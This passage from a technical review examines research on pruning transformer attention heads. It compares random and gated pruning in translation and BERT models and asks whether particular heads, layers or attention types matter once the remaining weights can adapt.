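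Scores varied little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.67% of the average score, or 0.2 BLEU. This limits how much any single head can matter once the model has adapted. At 60% pruning, a given head is present in 40% of draws, so a head worth $e$ BLEU would by itself produce a standard deviation of $e\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}$, or about $0.49e$. For that to stay within 0.2, $e$ can't be much more than 0.4. This limit is rough because there were only three draws per pruning level and the paper gives one standard deviation for all levels together.

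The table may understate the losses from pruning. The pruned models had 30 extra epochs of training, and Budhraja and colleagues don't say whether the intact models did too. Both scores rose after a quarter of the heads were removed, more likely because of the extra training than because those heads were harmful. The English-to-Russian model scored 29.59 BLEU with 25% of its heads removed. Measured from that score instead of the intact model's 29.09, it lost 0.65 BLEU at 60% pruning and 1.37 at 75%. These losses are probably too large, since 29.59 may be high by chance.

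The researchers fine-tuned BERT for 10 epochs after pruning and tested it on four GLUE tasks (MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2). Removing half the heads lowered average accuracy from 89.9% to 89.0%, with drops ranging from 0.3 points on QQP to 1.6 on QNLI. Removing 90%, which leaves about 14 heads, lowered the average to 82.9%.

On MNLI, BERT scored 78.9% with about 29 randomly chosen heads. Li, Cotterell and Sachan got 81.0% with 24 heads when they used gates to choose the heads and let the weights adapt, but only 47.5% when they chose 24 heads by gradient score and didn't retrain. At this level of pruning, randomly chosen heads with training did far better than heads chosen by gradient score without retraining. The two groups used different MNLI validation sets, but that can't account for a gap of 30 points.

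### Does the location of a head matter?

Voita and colleagues found that the decoder's surviving self-attention heads were mostly in its lower layers and its surviving cross-attention heads mostly in its higher layers. Budhraja and colleagues tested whether these locations matter. They also counted the encoder's lower layers as important, although Voita and colleagues reported the pattern only for the decoder.

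At each pruning level, they compared two versions of the English-to-Russian model. At 50%, for example, one version kept six heads in each important layer and two in each remaining layer, and the other did the reverse. Within each layer, they chose at random which heads to keep.

| Heads removed | More heads in "important" layers | Fewer heads in "important" layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
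| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Favouring the important layers gave the higher score three times out of five, and on average the two versions differed by only 0.04 BLEU. This is a mild test, though, because every layer kept at least one head in both versions, and at 75% pruning the choice was only between three heads and one.

The BERT experiments were harsher because they removed all the heads from some layers before fine-tuning. Pruning the bottom layers reduced performance less than pruning the top layers when one or three layers were pruned, but slightly more when six or eight were. Budhraja and colleagues conclude that neither end of the network is more important.

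The middle layers seemed to matter more than the top and bottom ones. Tests on four tasks compared removing two, four, six or eight middle layers with removing the same number split between the top and bottom. Removing the middle layers was worse in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions came when only two layers were removed, and the differences there were 0.3 points or less.

But the middle layers form one unbroken block, whereas the top and bottom layers form two shorter ones, so the problem might be losing many consecutive layers. To check, the researchers also removed every other layer.

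| Six of BERT's 12 layers without attention | Average accuracy on four tasks |
|---|---|
| None removed | 89.86% |
| Odd-numbered layers | 88.73% |
| Top three and bottom three | 88.25% |
| Even-numbered layers | 87.26% |
| Top six | 87.24% |
| Bottom six | 86.98% |
| Middle six | 86.37% |

They read this as a reason to avoid pruning consecutive layers, but the evidence is mixed. Removing the odd-numbered layers worked best, yet removing the even-numbered ones was no better than removing the top six. It is also unclear whether these figures are averages over several runs, since removing whole layers involves no random selection of heads.

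Removing 72 heads at random gave 88.99%, slightly better than any of these ways of removing 72 heads as whole layers. A random draw of that size almost never removes every head in a layer. Keeping some attention in each layer may matter more than keeping particular heads.

### Random pruning beside gated pruning

Budhraja and colleagues also pruned the English-to-Russian model to the same four head counts as Voita and colleagues. For each count, they tried three ways of dividing the remaining heads among the types of attention, and randomly chose which heads to keep within each type.

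| Heads kept (of 144) | Share removed | Gated pruning | Random pruning, best division | Random pruning, worst division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 48% | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| 58 | 60% | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.61 |
| 36 | 75% | −0.54 | −1.05 | −1.14 |
| 26 | 82% | −0.70 | −1.26 | −2.14 |

*Change in BLEU from each group's own full model, which scored 29.6 for gated pruning and 29.09 for random pruning.*

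With about half the heads left, the choice of heads made no visible difference. With 26 heads, gated pruning lost at least half a BLEU point less than random pruning. Random pruning did no better than training a small model from the start. In Voita and colleagues' experiments, models trained that way lost 1.04 BLEU with 36 heads and 1.19 with 26. At these sizes, pruning a trained model seems to help mainly if the right heads remain.

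The comparison is loose because the two groups had different baselines and trained differently. They also divided the heads differently, even where their numbers look identical. Voita and colleagues list encoder heads, then decoder self-attention, then cross-attention. Budhraja and colleagues reused the numbers but list cross-attention before decoder self-attention, so "5, 9, 12" means 12 cross-attention heads in the first paper and nine in the second. The swap may have been an oversight. Because of it, none of the random models with 58 heads or fewer gave cross-attention the largest share, whereas the gates always did.

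Part of the gates' advantage may therefore come from how many heads they left in each place. The test of important layers supports this. Its 36-head model kept 12 heads of each type and at least one in every layer, and it lost 0.61 or 0.74 BLEU, not much more than the 0.54 lost with gates. The uneven divisions of 36 heads each left one type with only eight heads and lost more than a point. If those eight were drawn at random from all 48 in the six layers, at least one layer would have no heads of that type about 84% of the time.

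Budhraja and colleagues found no consistent preference for any type of attention, and write that each division had the best score at least once. But in their figures, the division with the fewest encoder heads never came first, while the one with the fewest decoder self-attention heads came first at three of the four totals. Those three wins alone could easily be luck. If the three divisions were equally good, one of them would still win at least three times out of four in a third of such experiments.

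The result with 26 heads is harder to attribute to chance. The model scored 27.83 with five decoder self-attention heads, 27.24 with five encoder heads and 26.95 with five cross-attention heads. With only five cross-attention heads for six decoder layers, at least one layer in the last model had no access to the source sentence. The type of attention does seem to matter when very few heads remain.

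### The heads that no run singled out

In all these experiments, "important" refers to a layer or a type of attention. No run was designed to remove the positional or syntactic heads that Voita and colleagues had identified, or to keep only those. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would perform worse without them.

Random pruning is unlikely to remove every head that plays a given role unless few heads share it. If four of the 144 heads track the same relation and 75% of all heads are pruned, there is a 69% chance that at least one survives. Even if all four are pruned, 30 epochs of training may be enough for another head to learn the pattern. The good scores could mean either that the roles don't matter or that they matter so much that training restores them.

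Attention maps from the retrained models would help decide between these, but Budhraja and colleagues measured only how much BERT's attention weights changed during fine-tuning on MNLI. The average change differed by less than 10% between any two layers, and heads near the pruned ones did not change more than others. The researchers conclude that the remaining heads compensate about equally for the pruned ones.

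The size of the changes is weak evidence for that conclusion. BERT's weights move during fine-tuning whether or not any heads are missing, and the paper shows no unpruned model for comparison. A small change to one head's weights may also affect its output more than a large change to another's.

### "Good" and "bad" parts of BERT

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) came closer to testing particular heads in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, because they compared the parts of BERT that survived pruning with the parts that didn't. They fine-tuned BERT-base on nine GLUE tasks with five random seeds each, and, as noted earlier, the surviving heads differed a good deal between seeds.

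"When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning" ranked heads and each layer's feed-forward network by Michel and colleagues' gradient score. It then removed the lowest-ranked parts for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original score. The remaining parts formed the "good" subnetwork. The paper compared this with a random subnetwork of the same size and with a "bad" one, made of the discarded parts plus enough randomly chosen survivors to reach the same size.

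They tested each subnetwork twice, first right after pruning and then after resetting the remaining parts to their pre-trained weights and fine-tuning them again without the pruned parts.

| Subnetwork | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Good, after pruning | 76 | 83 | 84 | 77 |
| Random, after pruning | 64 | 69 | 69 | 48 |
| Bad, after pruning | 60 | 63 | 62 | 43 |
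| Good, fine-tuned again | 80 | 89 | 87 | 77 |
| Random, fine-tuned again | 79 | 84 | 89 | 68 |
| Bad, fine-tuned again | 80 | 77 | 86 | 68 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.*

Before the second round of fine-tuning, the good subnetwork beat the bad one by 16 points on MNLI and 22 on SST-2. Afterwards, the gaps were 0 and 1. On QNLI, the gap shrank from 20 points to 12, and the bad subnetwork's accuracy varied so much between seeds that the remaining gap is uncertain.

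However, the good and bad subnetworks shared many parts, because most good subnetworks contained more than half the model. If a good subnetwork contained 60% of the model, pruning had discarded only 40%, so a third of the parts in a bad subnetwork of the same size had to come from the good one. Prasanna and colleagues also chose the parts using the same validation examples they tested on, which favours the good subnetwork.

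Another experiment avoids the overlap. For each task, the researchers kept only the parts that had survived under all five seeds, about 10% to 30% of the model. They compared these with the same number of the parts least likely to survive, and with a random set of the remaining parts.

| Parts kept, then fine-tuned | MNLI | SST-2 | QNLI | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived under every seed | 76% | 84% | 83% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
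| Random | 75% | 85% | 76% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Least likely to survive | 77% | 83% | 57% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

*CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations with the correct answers, so 0 is no better than chance.*

The worst-ranked parts of BERT did as well as the best on MNLI and SST-2 but failed almost completely on CoLA and STS-B. Prasanna and colleagues emphasise that the choice hardly mattered on six of the nine tasks, but the other three show that it can matter a great deal. Small training sets may be part of the reason, since they give the weights less to adapt to. CoLA has about 10,000 examples and STS-B about 7,000, but QNLI, the third task, has over 100,000, so this can't be the whole explanation.

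Budhraja and colleagues left CoLA, STS-B and three other small tasks out of their BERT experiments because scores on them tend to be unstable. Their claim that random heads serve well is thus based mostly on tasks where Prasanna and colleagues found that the choice makes little difference. But Prasanna and colleagues removed feed-forward networks as well as heads, so the failures they found on CoLA and STS-B may not be due to the heads.

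Even the bad subnetworks kept something useful from pre-training. After fine-tuning, the larger ones averaged 67 points across the GLUE tasks, about the same as older recurrent networks. BERT models of the same size with random initial weights averaged 52.

### Did BERT's surviving heads have recognisable patterns?

Prasanna and colleagues also sorted the attention maps of heads that survived under every seed into the five types that Kovaleva and colleagues used. As in that study, they treated only heterogeneous maps as possible signs of linguistic structure. Surviving had almost no correlation with having a heterogeneous map (0.015).

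Because a map shows only attention weights, the analysis was repeated with each weight multiplied by the length of the vector it applies to. This reduces the apparent importance of markers, whose vectors are often short. The correlation was still only 0.025. An image classifier labelled the maps, with F1 scores of 0.81 for the original maps and 0.74 for the adjusted ones. Its mistakes would blur a weak relationship but are unlikely to hide a strong one.

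This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues, who found that heads with recognisable roles survived longest. The two groups disagree partly over what counts as a role. Many of BERT's important heads had diagonal maps, meaning they attended to neighbouring words. Voita and colleagues would call such heads positional and count them as specialised, while Prasanna and colleagues count them as not linguistic. The findings conflict most clearly over syntactic heads, but the BERT evidence on these is weak because "heterogeneous" covers every irregular map, whether or not it follows grammar.

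### Importance when the other heads can adapt

Most of these results fit together if "importance" has two meanings. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta, K)$ be the training loss of a model with weights $\theta$ and a set of heads $K$. Let $A$ be the set of all heads and $\theta^*$ the best weights for the full model. If everything else stays fixed, the cost of removing a set of heads $S$ is

$$C_{\text{fixed}}(S) = \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, A \setminus S) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, A).$$

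If the other weights can adapt, the cost is

$$C_{\text{adapted}}(S) = \min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, A \setminus S) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, A).$$

After heads are removed, the loss can never be higher when the remaining weights adapt than when they stay fixed at $\theta^*$, because the minimum is over all possible weights, including $\theta^*$. The difference is how much the rest of the model can make up for. Some sets of heads are easier to replace than others, so heads can rank in a different order under the two losses. Real training doesn't reach the exact minimum, and test scores can behave differently from training loss, but the distinction still holds.

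Michel and colleagues' gradient score estimates how much performance drops when one head is removed and the other weights stay fixed. Budhraja and colleagues measured something close to the drop for random sets of heads after the remaining weights are trained further. On MNLI, the difference between keeping the good and the bad parts of BERT was 16 points with the weights fixed and disappeared after further training.

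Heads are easiest to replace when a task has many solutions. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Their models learned to continue strings from a bounded Dyck language, which consists of balanced brackets nested to a limited depth. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not.

To predict a closing bracket, a model must identify the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. Wen and colleagues prove that, for a class of two-layer transformers, it is enough for each matched pair to cancel out in the attention output, so no head has to attend specifically to the unmatched bracket. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" add up to zero, leaving only that of "[". Many attention patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention, and models that used it were over 99% accurate.

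Ordinary training also led to many different solutions. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. All were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. To compare two models, they summed the squared differences between corresponding attention weights on the same string. The average was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns.

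The models did much worse on strings about 16 times as long as those in training, so solutions that look equally good on one test may not be equally good on another. Wen and colleagues conclude that examining a single head or weight matrix in isolation can be misleading about what a model does. They didn't remove trained heads, but their results make it plausible that a retrained model can reach a similar score with quite different heads.

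### One head for each feature

If heads can replace one another, something else must set the minimum number of heads needed. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) proposes a theoretical model in which this minimum depends on the data. The input is a sequence of random noise tokens, one of which also carries a signal. The signal is a combination of $F$ hidden directions, or features. A single attention layer with $H$ heads has to find this token and return it.

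During training, the heads first move together towards the average signal. They then separate and learn the features one after another, starting with the strongest. This resembles Michel and colleagues' finding that the split between useful and redundant heads appears early in training but not at the start.

The researchers trained models with eight heads ($H$) on data with four features ($F$). They removed heads one at a time with a greedy procedure and scaled up the output of the remaining heads to compensate. The models could lose about $H - F$ heads, or four of the eight, before the error rose much, which leaves roughly one head per feature. With ordinary softmax attention, however, each head learns a mixture of features, so heads and features don't match one to one.

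Sagitova and colleagues also tested two variants of softmax that let a head switch off when it has nothing to contribute. Heads in these models were more specialised. When pruning went past the limit, performance fell further than with ordinary softmax and varied more between training runs.

The theory suggests why the choice of heads should matter more without retraining. Suppose eight heads serve four features, with two heads for each. Four heads kept at random would cover all four features in only 16 of the 70 possible draws, or 23%, while a careful choice would always cover them. With retraining, a spare head might learn the missing feature, though Sagitova and colleagues didn't test this.

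Their model is much simpler than a real transformer. It has one attention layer, no feed-forward network and no residual connection, and it averages the outputs of its heads. The mathematical results also assume very long token vectors and fresh data at every training step. Some conclusions depend on these choices. For example, redundant heads add noise in this model but do almost no harm in a related theoretical model of another task.

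The theory also gives no way to count the features in a real task, so it can't predict how many heads a translation model needs. The number may depend on the data, which would be consistent with one gated pruning result, in which Voita and colleagues' model needed fewer encoder heads for short film subtitles than for news.
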